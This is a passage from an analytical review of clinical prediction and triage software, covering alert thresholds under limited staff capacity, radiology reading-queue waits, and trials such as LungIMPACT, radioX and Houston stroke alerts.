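The triage model was better than the clinicians, so hiding predictions gave up part of the benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, the auditor prevented most of the harm the model would have done, but a hospital could have prevented that harm more simply by not using the discharge model. In Nashville, the auditor did better than clinicians working alone by only 0.009, and in Boston it did slightly worse. An auditor would be most useful for a model that is much better than clinicians on some patients and much worse on others, and these averages do not show whether either model was like that.

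The discharge results may also be less reliable than the triage results. About half of the patients counted as returning within 30 days, and a simple decision to admit or discharge predicted surprisingly well which patients did. The outcome may therefore partly reflect the decision itself.

Brown and colleagues used simulated clinicians. They varied the 20% acceptance rate and got similar results, but did not test what happens without either rule. Because the simulated clinicians never lowered their concern, an auditor could prevent needless escalation but not false reassurance, which was the more serious error in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment.

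Real staff would also have to interpret the missing predictions. Brown and colleagues warn that staff might start to ignore a prediction that appears only some of the time, or trust it too much when it does appear. They propose a trial with three groups of clinicians, who would see all of the predictions, only those the auditor lets through, or none. Such a trial could also show whether triage nurses take a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is safe, when it may mean the model's prediction is uncertain.

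## Setting the threshold when staff are limited

A threshold chosen for its sensitivity can mean far more work at one site than at another, as the four health systems with Epic's sepsis model showed. The same was true of a model in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* that uses data from the first six hours of an intensive care stay to predict death within 30 days. To catch 90% of deaths, staff would have had to review 37 of every 100 patients in one database and 75 of every 100 in another. Capping the workload instead makes sensitivity vary between sites. When the model flagged only the riskiest 10% of patients, it caught 52% of deaths in the first database and 34% in the second.

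Neither method accounts for how many patients staff can see, or how many they would see without any flag. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model that includes both.

### Flags, requests and slots

The model has N people and M slots of a limited resource, such as clinic appointments or bedside checks. Each person has a true risk between 0 and 1. The probability that a slot is requested for a person is p0 without a flag and p0 + Δ with one. The request can come from a patient who books a scan or from a clinician who asks for a patient to be checked. If there are more requests than slots, the slots are allocated at random among the people with requests.

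If the algorithm flags a share f of people, then:

- expected requests = N × (p0 + Δ × f)
- slots filled = M or the expected requests, whichever is smaller
- average risk per request = (p0 × average risk of everyone + Δ × f × average risk of the flagged) / (p0 + Δ × f)

Chan and colleagues want to maximise the expected number of true cases that get a slot, which equals the number of slots filled multiplied by the average risk per request.

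A hospital can miss true cases by flagging too few people or too many. If it flags too few, slots stay empty while some people who need them never ask. If it flags too many, requests exceed slots and people at lower risk take slots from people at higher risk, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalisation. Those lower-risk people may be unflagged people who asked anyway or flagged people at only moderate risk. Flagging more people reduces the share of requests that come from unflagged people but adds requests from people at moderate risk.

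### A clinic with 100 people

In Chan and colleagues' example, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. An unflagged person requests a slot with probability 0.1 and a flagged person with probability 0.6.

If the clinic flags the top 40%, the 40 flagged people make 24 requests, with an average risk of 0.8, and the other 60 make 6 requests, with an average risk of 0.3. These 30 requests contain 24 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3 = 21 expected cases.

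With 40 slots, the clinic serves all 21 cases but leaves ten slots empty. If it flags the top 60% instead, it gets 36 requests with an average risk of 0.7 and four with an average risk of 0.2. That fills every slot and serves 36 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2 = 26 cases.

With 10 slots, flagging 40% produces 30 requests, of which only a third get a slot, so 7.0 cases are served. Flagging 30% produces 18 requests with an average risk of 0.85 and seven with an average of 0.35, for a total of 17.75 expected cases. Ten of the 25 requests get a slot, so 7.1 cases are served.

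The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

| Share flagged | Requests | Average risk per request | Cases served, 10 slots | Cases served, 20 slots | Cases served, 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 15 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
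| 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A better threshold lets a clinic with 40 slots serve five more cases, but a clinic with 10 slots gains only a tenth of a case. While slots are empty, each extra flag can give one to someone who would otherwise have missed out. Once the slots are full, an extra flag only changes who gets them, and the people it adds are not very different from those they displace. A clinic with few slots can therefore flag anywhere between 20% and 40% of people and lose almost no cases, but flagging nobody or everybody would lose it 30% of the cases it could serve.

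These figures are based on expected numbers, but actual numbers vary from day to day. A clinic that expects 40 requests for 40 slots will get fewer than 40 on some days and more on others. Nearly two slots would stay empty on average, so the 26 cases would be closer to 25.

### Why filling the slots is not always enough

Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy is to work out two shares and flag whichever is larger. One is the share that just fills the slots, which is (M/N − p0) / Δ. The other is the share that gives the highest average risk per request. (They state the rule in terms of thresholds, so they take the lower of two thresholds.)

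To find the share with the highest average risk, the clinic flags people in ranked order until the next person's risk is no higher than the average risk of the requests it already expects. In the example, it stops at 29%, where the next person's risk and the average are both 0.71.

With 40 slots, the clinic would have to flag (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 60%, to fill them. This is more than 29%, so the clinic should flag 60%. With 10 slots, that share is zero, because ten requests arrive even when nothing is flagged. A clinic that matched its flags to its capacity would then switch the algorithm off and serve 5.0 cases instead of 7.1.

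Matching the number of flags to capacity fails here because flags not only fill slots but also give people at high risk a better chance against everyone else who asks for one. If only flagged people could get slots, there would be no such competition, and matching would be the best policy. In the example, matching is also best once the clinic has about 25 slots. With fewer slots, the best share of people to flag stays at 29%, however short of staff the clinic is.

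### Why AUC can pick the wrong algorithm

AUC measures performance across all thresholds, including many that a hospital would never use. A hospital that can check only a few patients needs an algorithm that places many true cases in the top 5% or 10% of scores. Another algorithm may have a higher AUC because it better ranks patients with mid-range scores, whom this hospital will not flag.

Chan and colleagues propose a measure called Operational AUC. For a given number of slots, they take the algorithm's best threshold and calculate:

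(M/N) × (p0 + Δ × sensitivity) / (p0 + Δ × f)

They then average the result over the range of capacities the hospital expects. In the formula, a true case leads to a request with probability p0 + Δ × sensitivity, and a request gets a slot with probability (M/N) / (p0 + Δ × f). The product of these two probabilities is the share of true cases that get a slot.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients and 20 slots, and flags the top 10% of patients. With the same request probabilities as before, it gets 30 requests, two-thirds of which succeed. If the algorithm flags half of the true cases at that threshold, 35% of true cases lead to a request and 23% get a slot. If it flags 40% of them at the same threshold, only 20% get a slot, whatever the algorithm's overall AUC.

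To calculate operational AUC, a hospital has to know its capacity and how its staff respond to flags, neither of which is needed for AUC. The result may not apply to another hospital.

### The New York simulation

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on real risk scores, using records of 85,160 visits to eight adult hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. The hospitals were considering putting patients with high sepsis scores on a watch list. A physician assistant would check patients on the list, but could check only some of them.

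The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 200 patients, about as many as one physician assistant covers in a shift, and varied the number of possible checks from 10 to 100. They set p0 at 0.1 and the probability of a request after a flag at 0.6. A check counted as a success if the patient developed sepsis within eight hours.

They compared their rule with two fixed thresholds. Flagging the top 20% of scores caught 66% of sepsis cases, and flagging the top 40% caught 78%. With a fixed threshold, staff would serve up to 40% fewer cases than with the best threshold. Making up a 40% shortfall would take about two-thirds more staff time.

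The 40% loss came from flagging 40% of patients when few checks were available. Flagging 20% lost at most about 20%. Chan and colleagues present both rates as typical choices, but the four health systems in the 2026 validation of Epic's model would have flagged only 5% to 19% of visits at a sensitivity of 60%. A hospital that already flags few patients would probably gain less from the new rule than the 40% loss suggests.

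The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a hospital matches flags to capacity. In the main text, this does poorly when checks are scarce, but an appendix reports almost no loss at any capacity. The main text fits the model better. With 10 checks and 20 unprompted requests, matching would mean flagging nobody, and a patient with sepsis would have a 5% chance of being checked. Flagging the top 20% would raise that chance to about 11%.

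The researchers compared Epic's second sepsis model, which had an AUC of 0.826, with a model they trained on the New York data, which had an AUC of 0.806. With 10 to 30 checks available, the locally trained model served 13.1% more cases on average and up to 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC. With 40 or more checks, the two models did about equally well. The locally trained model had a higher Operational AUC, at 0.39 compared with 0.34. These values are hard to reconcile with the sensitivities in the same paper, so their ranking is more informative than their size.

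A third model, which the researchers trained on different data from the same patients, had the highest AUC, at 0.854. It beat Epic's model by up to 20.7%. Its AUC was almost 0.05 higher than that of the model at 0.806, but this made no measurable difference to the number of cases served.

These percentages represent few patients. Sepsis followed within eight hours in about 0.7% of the observations, which would mean 1.4 cases in a group of 200. Even if the hospital flagged everyone and had enough staff, staff would check at most 60% of those cases. A 22.8% advantage therefore means checking at most about one extra patient with sepsis every six shifts. This could still be worthwhile, since changing a threshold takes little effort, but the simulation did not test whether earlier checks would improve survival.

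### If staff can choose whom to see first

People at low risk can take slots from people at high risk only if the service does not rank requests by risk. Random allocation describes an online booking page reasonably well, but a physician assistant with a watch list may be able to start with the highest scores. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation in which a team that tries to prevent readmissions sees the patients with the highest predicted risk until it reaches its daily limit. The underlying study, *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, was an earlier attempt to judge models by their effect in a working service.

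Ranking would help the 100-person clinic much more than a better threshold would. If its 10 slots went to the people at highest risk among those who asked, it would serve 9.2 cases instead of 7.1. It could then use any threshold that flagged at least 17% of people. With 40 slots, ranking would add less than one case, because most people who asked would get a slot anyway.

The example assumes a perfect algorithm, though. A real one misses some patients, and ranking by score puts them at the back of the queue. If a nurse asks for a check because an unflagged patient looks grey and confused, that request should not wait behind 20 patients with moderate scores. A hospital that ranks requests would need to let clinicians move a patient up.

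Chan and colleagues also simulated ranking. When half of the slots went to the highest scores and the rest went at random, the threshold from their original rule was still close to the best. They report that fixed thresholds could lose up to 50% at low capacity even when every slot went to the highest scores. This is surprising because, with 10 checks available, flagging the top 20% of 200 patients already produces about 24 requests from flagged patients, more than enough to fill every slot with high scorers.

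### If response rates are not fixed

A clinician who worked with the researchers estimated the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 in the New York simulation. Measured responses are sometimes much weaker. In the SCREEN trial, visible alerts raised the share of flagged patients who got a lactate test from about 10% to 14%. If a flag raised the chance of a request by only four percentage points, the clinic with 10 slots would serve 5.4 cases at its best threshold, compared with 5.0 if it flagged nobody. The clinic would gain more from getting staff to respond to flags than from adjusting the threshold.

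The basic model also assumes that unprompted requests are unrelated to risk. But clinicians notice many sick patients without software, as the Michigan study of Epic's first model found. Suppose the people who ask unprompted in the 100-person clinic have an average risk of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With 10 slots, the best share to flag falls from 29% to about 15%. If the clinic flagged nobody, it would still serve 8.0 cases, close to the best possible 8.5. In an extension of their model, Chan and colleagues also find that when higher-risk people are more likely to ask unprompted, the hospital can flag fewer people and loses less by matching flags to capacity.

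Hospitals could estimate both probabilities from their own records. In a test on simulated data, Chan and colleagues found that using estimates from only 100 people lost about 1% of the attainable benefit, because results change little near the best threshold. Real records are harder to interpret because flagged patients are usually sicker. Staff would have checked more of them even without the flag, so a simple comparison with unflagged patients would overstate the flag's effect.

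### If more flags mean less attention

In the model, a flag has the same effect whether the hospital sends ten a day or a hundred. In practice, frequent alerts can wear staff down, as the TREWS records suggested and *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) warns.

Fatigue could reverse the advice to flag more people when slots are empty. With 40 slots, flagging 60% of people serves 26 cases and flagging 40% serves 21. But if the extra flags lowered the request rate among flagged people from 60% to below about 48%, flagging 40% would serve more cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who become less responsive as an algorithm gives them more positive recommendations. That decline is also an assumption, so the simulation can't show how quickly a hospital's nurses would tire.

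Chan and colleagues let the effect of a flag vary with the patient's score, and a similar rule still works when patients at higher risk respond more. But they don't let the effect vary with the number of flags, which matters when they analyze a hospital that can either page a nurse or show a quiet flag in the record. They conclude that if there is no limit on pages, the hospital should page a nurse about every patient worth flagging and never use the quiet flag. That follows only because their model includes no penalty for interruptions.

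If pages are limited, they should go to the patients with the highest scores, and the quiet flag needs its own threshold. In the New York simulation, putting the quiet flag on every patient could lose about 60% of the attainable benefit when checks were scarce, because the flag then gave high-risk patients no advantage over others.

### Thresholds that change with the queue

Chan and colleagues choose one threshold for a fixed number of slots, but a department may have three places free at nine o'clock and none at eleven. Hu, Li and Wager (2025), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, study how the threshold should change as places fill up. They prove that the best policy is to give a patient a place if:

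benefit to this patient > expected loss to later patients from using the place now

The expected loss depends on how busy the service is but not on who is asking, so it acts as a threshold for each state of the queue. The proof assumes that the mix of arriving patients does not depend on how busy the service is or on earlier decisions.

Suppose an emergency department has one fast-track place left, and a patient with a sprained ankle would save 20 minutes by taking it. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that someone who would save 100 minutes will arrive before another place opens. Giving the place to the patient with the sprain has an expected loss of 25 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes saved, so that patient should join the regular queue. If three places were free, the chance that this one would be needed might be only 5%. The expected loss would then be five minutes, and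 the patient should get the place.

Hu and colleagues simulated a fast track with room for three patients and a regular queue with room for ten. A quarter of the patients suffered much more from delay than the rest. Nearly everyone benefited from the fast track, so a policy based only on the current patient's benefit sent almost everyone there and filled it. The best policy sent fewer patients there, so those who could not wait were more likely to find a place. In another simulation, of a customer support line, the best policy was selective even when the queue was short, because admitting people who gained little would lengthen the wait for those who came next.

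The researchers also developed a method for learning these thresholds from past records. In simulations with 2,000 to 10,000 arrivals, the method did better than two general-purpose learning methods and came closer to the best possible result as the data grew. They have not tested it in a hospital, where staff might not follow the recommendation and the mix of patients changes during the day.

Hu and colleagues' approach has the advantage of ranking patients by how much they would benefit rather than by how ill they are likely to become. A patient with a very high sepsis score who is already on antibiotics may gain little from another check. But benefit is harder to estimate than risk because it requires data on similar patients who did and did not get the treatment.

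A moving threshold also changes what a flag means. At the sensitivities and false positive rates in the New York simulation, a flag multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 3.5 when the hospital flags the top 20% and by 2 when it flags the top 40%. A nurse should react differently to the same alert on a quiet morning and a busy evening, but may not know that the threshold has moved. A missing flag is even easier to misread, because it could mean that the patient is at low risk or that nobody is free.

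### Should staffing decide who is flagged?

Some researchers recommend thresholds that depend on local resources. *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model*, on a model that predicts death within six months in long-term care, suggests that each facility consider its resources, its capacity for palliative care, and what residents and families want. Local thresholds seem sensible when a flag leads to a conversation that can wait a week. They are harder to defend for sepsis, because a patient who would be flagged during the day could go unflagged at night.

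In the 100-person clinic with 10 slots, moving from flagging 40% of people to flagging 30% raises the number of cases served by only 0.1. But the chance of getting a slot drops from 20% to 4% for the ten people with risks between 0.6 and 0.7, while it rises from 20% to 24% for people at higher risk. A clinic could reasonably decide that the total gain is too small to justify taking the flag away from people who are more likely than not to be ill.

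A fixed threshold also treats people unequally. If 30 people ask for 10 slots, 20 go without, and a first-come, first-served system may favour those who can phone at eight in the morning. A stricter threshold is easier to justify when it spares many low-risk people a pointless alert than when it only reorders people with similar risks.

A stricter threshold can also hide a staff shortage. If a hospital raises its threshold whenever it is short of staff, fewer flags go unanswered and it appears from its records to be coping. Hospitals with the fewest staff would appear to have the fewest patients in need, which could weaken their case for more money.

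Hospitals can also partly choose their capacity. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose a way to calculate how much of a model's net benefit remains when resources run out. Net benefit is the good done by acting on true flags minus the harm done by acting on false ones. In their example, a hospital with only three intensive care beds loses part of the benefit of a model that flags patients for admission. The hospital can recover some of that loss by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but acting on a false flag then does more harm because it also takes a bed from surgery.

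Calculations like these can also inform staffing. In the 100-person clinic with 10 slots, an eleventh slot would serve about 0.7 more cases, seven times the gain from moving the threshold from 40% to 30%. A hospital could also track its staffing shortage by recording every patient whose score passes a fixed clinical threshold, even when it alerts staff to only some of them. The number of patients recorded without an alert would show how many the hospital wanted to check but could not.

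## Why faster flags may not bring faster care

A radiology department eventually reads every X-ray, unlike a clinic with ten slots, which has to turn some people away. Flagging an X-ray therefore changes when someone reads it. The time this saves depends on the length of the queue, and whether it helps the patient depends on what happens after the report.

### A queue with one reader

Suppose one radiologist reads images in order of arrival. A read takes S minutes on average, and the load, ρ, is the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. The average wait before someone opens an image is:

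wait without flags = ρS / (1 − ρ)

Now suppose that software flags a share f of the images. The radiologist finishes the image in hand, then reads flagged images before the others:

wait if flagged = ρS / (1 − fρ)

wait if not flagged = ρS / [(1 − fρ) × (1 − ρ)]

These formulas are simplified from *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). They assume that images arrive at random, that most reads are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that the software doesn't change how long a read takes. The numerator, ρS, is the average time left on whatever the radiologist is reading when a new image arrives. Dividing by 1 − fρ adds the wait for other flagged images, and dividing by 1 − ρ as well adds the wait for the rest of the queue.

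With 10-minute reads and a load of 80%, ρS is 8 minutes, so without flags the average wait is 8 / 0.2, or 40 minutes. If the software flags 20% of images, flagged ones wait 8 / 0.84, or about 9.5 minutes, and the rest wait about 48. The same calculation at other loads gives:

| Load | Everyone, without flags | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 5.6 min | 11 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 9.5 min | 48 min |
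| 95% | 190 min | 12 min | 235 min |

At 50% load, a flag saves less than five minutes because hardly any images are waiting. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, also found that triage software saved the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. They used an earlier FDA model that also covered departments with two radiologists and emergency interruptions. Their model assumes that the radiologist stops reading the current image as soon as a flagged one arrives. In the 80% example, that would cut the wait for flagged images to about 2 minutes and raise it for the others to about 50.

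At 80% load, the average wait across all images is 40 minutes with or without flags, because reordering a queue only moves the waiting from some patients to others.

If the software also slows the radiologist down, total waiting time grows, and in a busy department even a small slowdown can add a lot. In Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a radiologist in Glasgow estimated that checking the output of chest X-ray software might mean 1,400 reports a week instead of 1,500. At that rate each read takes about 7% longer, which in the example would raise the load from 80% to 86% and the average wait from 40 minutes to 64. Flagged images would still wait only 11 minutes, but the others would wait 78. The 1,400 figure was one person's guess, and most of the staff interviewed noticed little or no effect on their workload, but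 three radiologists who regularly read chest X-rays said the software slowed them down.

### Who waits longer

Some of the patients who wait longer have the condition that the software is looking for, because the software missed it. The average effect on true cases follows from the formulas above:

average time saved = (sensitivity − f) × (wait if not flagged − wait if flagged)

At 80% load, with a sensitivity of 90% and 20% of images flagged, true cases save 0.7 × 38, or about 27 minutes on average. But the one in ten that the software misses wait 48 minutes instead of 40. A lower threshold would miss fewer true cases but flag more images. If the hospital had to flag half of all images to reach a sensitivity of 98%, the average saving would fall slightly, to about 26 minutes, and everyone without a flag would wait 67 minutes.

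Patients with a different urgent condition can also lose out. The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage devices for medical images, and most of them look for a single condition. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled one radiologist reading brain scans, including scans from patients with three emergencies. These were a blocked large artery, which causes a stroke, and two kinds of bleeding, subdural (beneath the brain's outer lining) and subarachnoid (in the space around the brain). They took the software's accuracy from the average of cleared devices and assumed 30-minute reads. With those inputs and a load of 80%, the formulas give these average waits:

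| Patient's condition | No software | Software for blocked arteries | Software for blocked arteries and subdural bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 min | 33 min | 38 min |
| Subdural bleeding | 120 min | 126 min | 37 min |
| Subarachnoid bleeding | 120 min | 126 min | 139 min |

The second device greatly helps patients with subdural bleeding, while those with a blocked artery wait only about five minutes longer. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding, for which this department has no software, wait nearly 20 minutes longer than they would with no devices. A few of them move up the queue because the subdural software wrongly flags their bleeding as subdural. Mastrianni and colleagues found that if this software raised enough false alarms, these patients would wait less than before.

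The department could also rank the flags, so that the radiologist reads suspected blocked arteries before suspected subdural bleeding. That would shorten waits for the first group, lengthen them for the second, and do nothing for patients whose conditions have no software. A study that measured waits only for the conditions with software would miss the delay to that last group. These results come from a model, though, and nobody has yet checked the version with several devices against a real department. Both the savings and the delays are also largest when there is only one radiologist.

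### LungIMPACT: 13 hours in a 46-day pathway

These models cover only the time until the radiologist opens the image. The LungIMPACT trial followed patients through to diagnosis and treatment. Between July 2023 and December 2024, software called qXR analysed chest X-rays that GPs had requested at the five trusts. Woznitza and colleagues randomised weekdays at each site to have prioritisation on or off. When it was on, a suspicious X-ray triggered a notification in the worklist so that staff could report it immediately. Reporters saw the software's marks when they opened the image on either kind of day, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the reading order.

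| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| CT scan, if the report was coded for one | 6 days | 7 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

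Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups.

The 53-day figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray, such as those after a later emergency visit. When the researchers checked records by hand, they found that none of the scans done more than 14 days after the X-ray had been prompted by it. The 8-day figure is therefore more relevant, and its confidence interval includes differences of less than a day in either direction.

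An analysis limited to scans within 14 days could still miss a benefit if prioritisation moved some later scans into that window. Slightly more patients had a scan within 14 days when prioritisation was on (1,452 of 42,833, or 3.4%) than when it was off (1,314 of 44,112, or 3.0%). This is at most weak evidence of such a shift, because it was not one of the trial's planned outcomes and the numbers scanned within 72 hours were almost the same (241 and 236).

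Only those 477 scans met England's 72-hour standard, and 172 of them took place on the same day as the X-ray. Even among the 2,766 scans done within 14 days, only about one in six met the standard.

The result for diagnosis is less certain than the result for CT, because only 558 patients had lung cancer. The confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. Woznitza and colleagues call the lack of effect conclusive, which is fair for the ten-day improvement they designed the trial to detect. But the 13 hours saved on the report is only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis, so the trial could not have detected the effect even if every hour saved had led to an earlier diagnosis. Even instant reports would have saved only about two days.

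A hospital that used prioritisation every day might not gain even 13 hours. Reports took about two days, so X-rays from "on" and "off" days probably sat in the same worklists, and flagged X-rays from an "on" day could be read before those from the "off" day before it. Part of the gap may be the extra delay this caused for X-rays from "off" days. The trial also left out X-rays of inpatients and emergency patients, some of whom may have waited longer while staff read the flagged X-rays.

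### Cancers that only the software called abnormal

The software and the report differed on at least one finding for 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of those in the trial. The researchers compared 29 kinds of finding, so many of these differences had nothing to do with cancer. Experienced radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of the X-rays. The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,750 cases with actionable findings, but this number seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The recommendations listed in the paper add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays reviewed, including 672 referrals for suspected lung cancer and 559 nodules (small, round spots) that needed a CT scan. The reporter had not necessarily missed these findings, because the software and the report could both have identified a mass, for example, but differed on the size of the heart.

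The 558 patients with lung cancer give a better idea of what disagreement can cost. In this table, "abnormal" means that the software or the reporter noted any abnormality at all:

| X-ray result | Patients | Median time to CT | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abnormal | 450 | 8 days | 38 days |
| Only the reporter abnormal | 22 | 15 days | 50 days |
| Only the software abnormal | 53 | 46 days | 106 days |
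| Both normal | 33 | 72 days | 177 days |

Reading the third group's X-rays sooner would not have helped, because the reporter called them normal despite having the software's results. In British breast screening, such a disagreement would go to arbitration, but here the next step depended on the report.

The gap between 106 and 38 days overstates how much time these 53 patients lost. Cancers that both the software and the reporter detected were probably larger and easier to diagnose. The software may also have marked something other than the cancer, as happened for many women in the London breast screening study. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few clear mistakes by the reporter. Scanning everyone whose X-ray only the software flagged as abnormal would also mean scanning many people without cancer. Where the software and the reporter disagreed, the software had marked nodules on 7,089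 X-rays, and the reviewers agreed with only 18% of these marks.

Still, there may be more to gain from diagnosing the 53 patients sooner than from changing the reading order. Diagnosing just five of them 68 days sooner would save slightly more total waiting time than diagnosing all 558 patients 13 hours sooner.

### radioX: an hour sooner, a month faster

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radioX, found a large benefit from faster reporting without AI (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*). Radiographers at Homerton University Hospital in London reported 8,682 chest X-rays requested by GPs. In randomly chosen half-day sessions, they aimed to report each X-ray before the patient left, and the hospital offered a same-day CT scan to anyone with a suspicious result. In the other sessions, they had 24 hours to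 report.

The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it, although the median reporting times were only about an hour apart (zero hours versus one hour). The reduction in reporting time was 13 times as large in LungIMPACT, but it had no clear effect on diagnosis.

The radioX result rests on only 49 cancers at one hospital, with a P value of 0.03. The researchers had planned to measure time to treatment, but switched to time to diagnosis because the date of diagnosis was easier to define. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 70 days with immediate reporting and at least 78 days without it, a much smaller gap than the one between the medians. A larger trial might well find an improvement of less than a month. However, the comparison group doesn't seem to have been unusually slow, since the median was also 63 days at a neighbouring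 hospital with the usual pathway, although that hospital had only 11 cancers.

### Why the two trials differ

The most likely explanation is that in radioX patients were still in the building and could have a scan that day, as 15 of the 49 patients with cancer did. Once a patient has gone home, a report an hour late can have the same effect as one a day late, because someone still has to contact the patient and find an appointment. In LungIMPACT, most patients had left long before the report, even with prioritisation.

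Other differences between the trials may have contributed. Patients in LungIMPACT's comparison group had a diagnosis after 46 days rather than 63, so there was less time to save. Radiographers there could also raise an urgent concern whether or not prioritisation was on that day, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Woznitza gives the researchers' explanation in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". The later steps include telling the patient, CT and clinic appointments, and a meeting of specialists. Saving a few hours can make no difference when a later step has a fixed date. If the specialists meet once a week, being ready 13 hours sooner gets only about one patient in 13 into an earlier meeting.

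Interviews with staff at the five trusts suggest that the bottleneck differed between sites. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) describes one department with 13 reporting radiographers that already offered same-day CT scans. Staff there expected little benefit because they had few delays for the software to remove. A consultant radiologist elsewhere said there were no spare CT slots, so scanning flagged patients sooner would delay other people: "you squeeze a balloon". Moving an image up the reading queue delays others in the same way. Prioritisation may therefore have done little to speed up care at either site.

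These interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2024, so they capture expectations and early impressions, not a full year of use. They also showed that radiographers tended to go along with a flag even when they suspected it was false, because they would be accountable for a missed cancer. This could lead to more CT requests and a longer queue for the scanner. LungIMPACT could not measure this effect because reporters saw the software's marks on every day of the trial, so any extra requests would have affected both groups.

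Woznitza and colleagues chose not to require staff to review flagged X-rays before patients left, because that would have changed the pathway as well as the reading order. The two changes could work well together, though. Homerton reported every X-ray on the spot, but few hospitals have enough staff to do that. In the one-reader example at 80% load, a flagged patient waits less than ten minutes for a reader, which is short enough for the patient to stay in the department. Hospitals could therefore use software to reserve immediate reports for the patients most likely to need a scan, provided a reader is on duty and the scanner has a free slot.

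### Changing what follows the flag

Hospitals in Glasgow used the same software as LungIMPACT and changed both the reading order and how patients were sent for a CT scan. Normally, the result went to the patient's GP, who told the patient and requested the scan. Under the new pathway, hospital office staff could phone patients with suspected cancer and arrange it. Steel and colleagues interviewed 16 members of staff before the change and 14 of them again afterwards. They reported that patients now had a CT scan within a few days. One patient with lung cancer recalled having the scan after three or four days and starting treatment within three weeks.

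The new pathway also created extra work. Some office staff felt that phoning patients about possible cancer was not their job, and a radiographer estimated that about one patient in ten rang back in a panic. Worried calls became less common after the health board reminded GPs to warn patients that they might need an immediate scan.

These are the impressions of a few volunteers, only two of them patients with cancer. The interviews were part of RADICAL, a randomised study of the same change, and its measurements of time to CT will be better evidence. Even those may not separate the effect of the software from that of the phone calls. Woznitza and colleagues raise the same problem with two before-and-after studies of X-ray software. In one, the average time to cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, office support and someone to guide patients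 through the process. In the other, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after an extensive redesign.

The British government is expanding the use of this kind of software anyway. In June 2026, less than three months after the LungIMPACT results came out, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to bring chest X-ray software to every NHS trust in England by 2029. It cites early data that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days for the most complex cases before. LungIMPACT doesn't show that the rollout is a mistake, because it did not compare hospitals with and without the software. The software might still help by catching cancers that reporters would miss. But the government expects faster reading to lead to faster diagnosis and treatment,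 which did not happen in LungIMPACT.

A faster report has some value of its own. Most people who have a chest X-ray don't have cancer, and an earlier all-clear spares them days of worry. Prioritisation is a poor way to do this, because it moves normal-looking X-rays to the back of the queue.

### Stroke alerts: a team that is ready to act

In stroke care, hospitals are often ready to act before the alert arrives. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it through a catheter, usually inserted at the groin. This procedure is called thrombectomy, and brain tissue can die with every minute of delay. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested alerts at four Houston hospitals that already had dedicated thrombectomy teams and scanned the arteries of every patient with a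 suspected stroke. The software analysed each scan within about five minutes and alerted the whole team by phone. The hospitals switched on the alerts one at a time in random order, except that the main academic hospital went last.

The study covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the alerts saved 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Nearly all of the saving was between the scan and the procedure, where an alert could be expected to help. Unlike a flag in a worklist, the alert went straight to the people who would treat the patient, so they could start preparing before a radiologist had reported the scan.

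The alert came with an app that let the team view the scan and message one another, so the trial can't separate the alert's effect from the app's. Staff may also have worked faster because colleagues could now see how long each step took. Because the trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, it does not show how much time the teams lost to false alerts.

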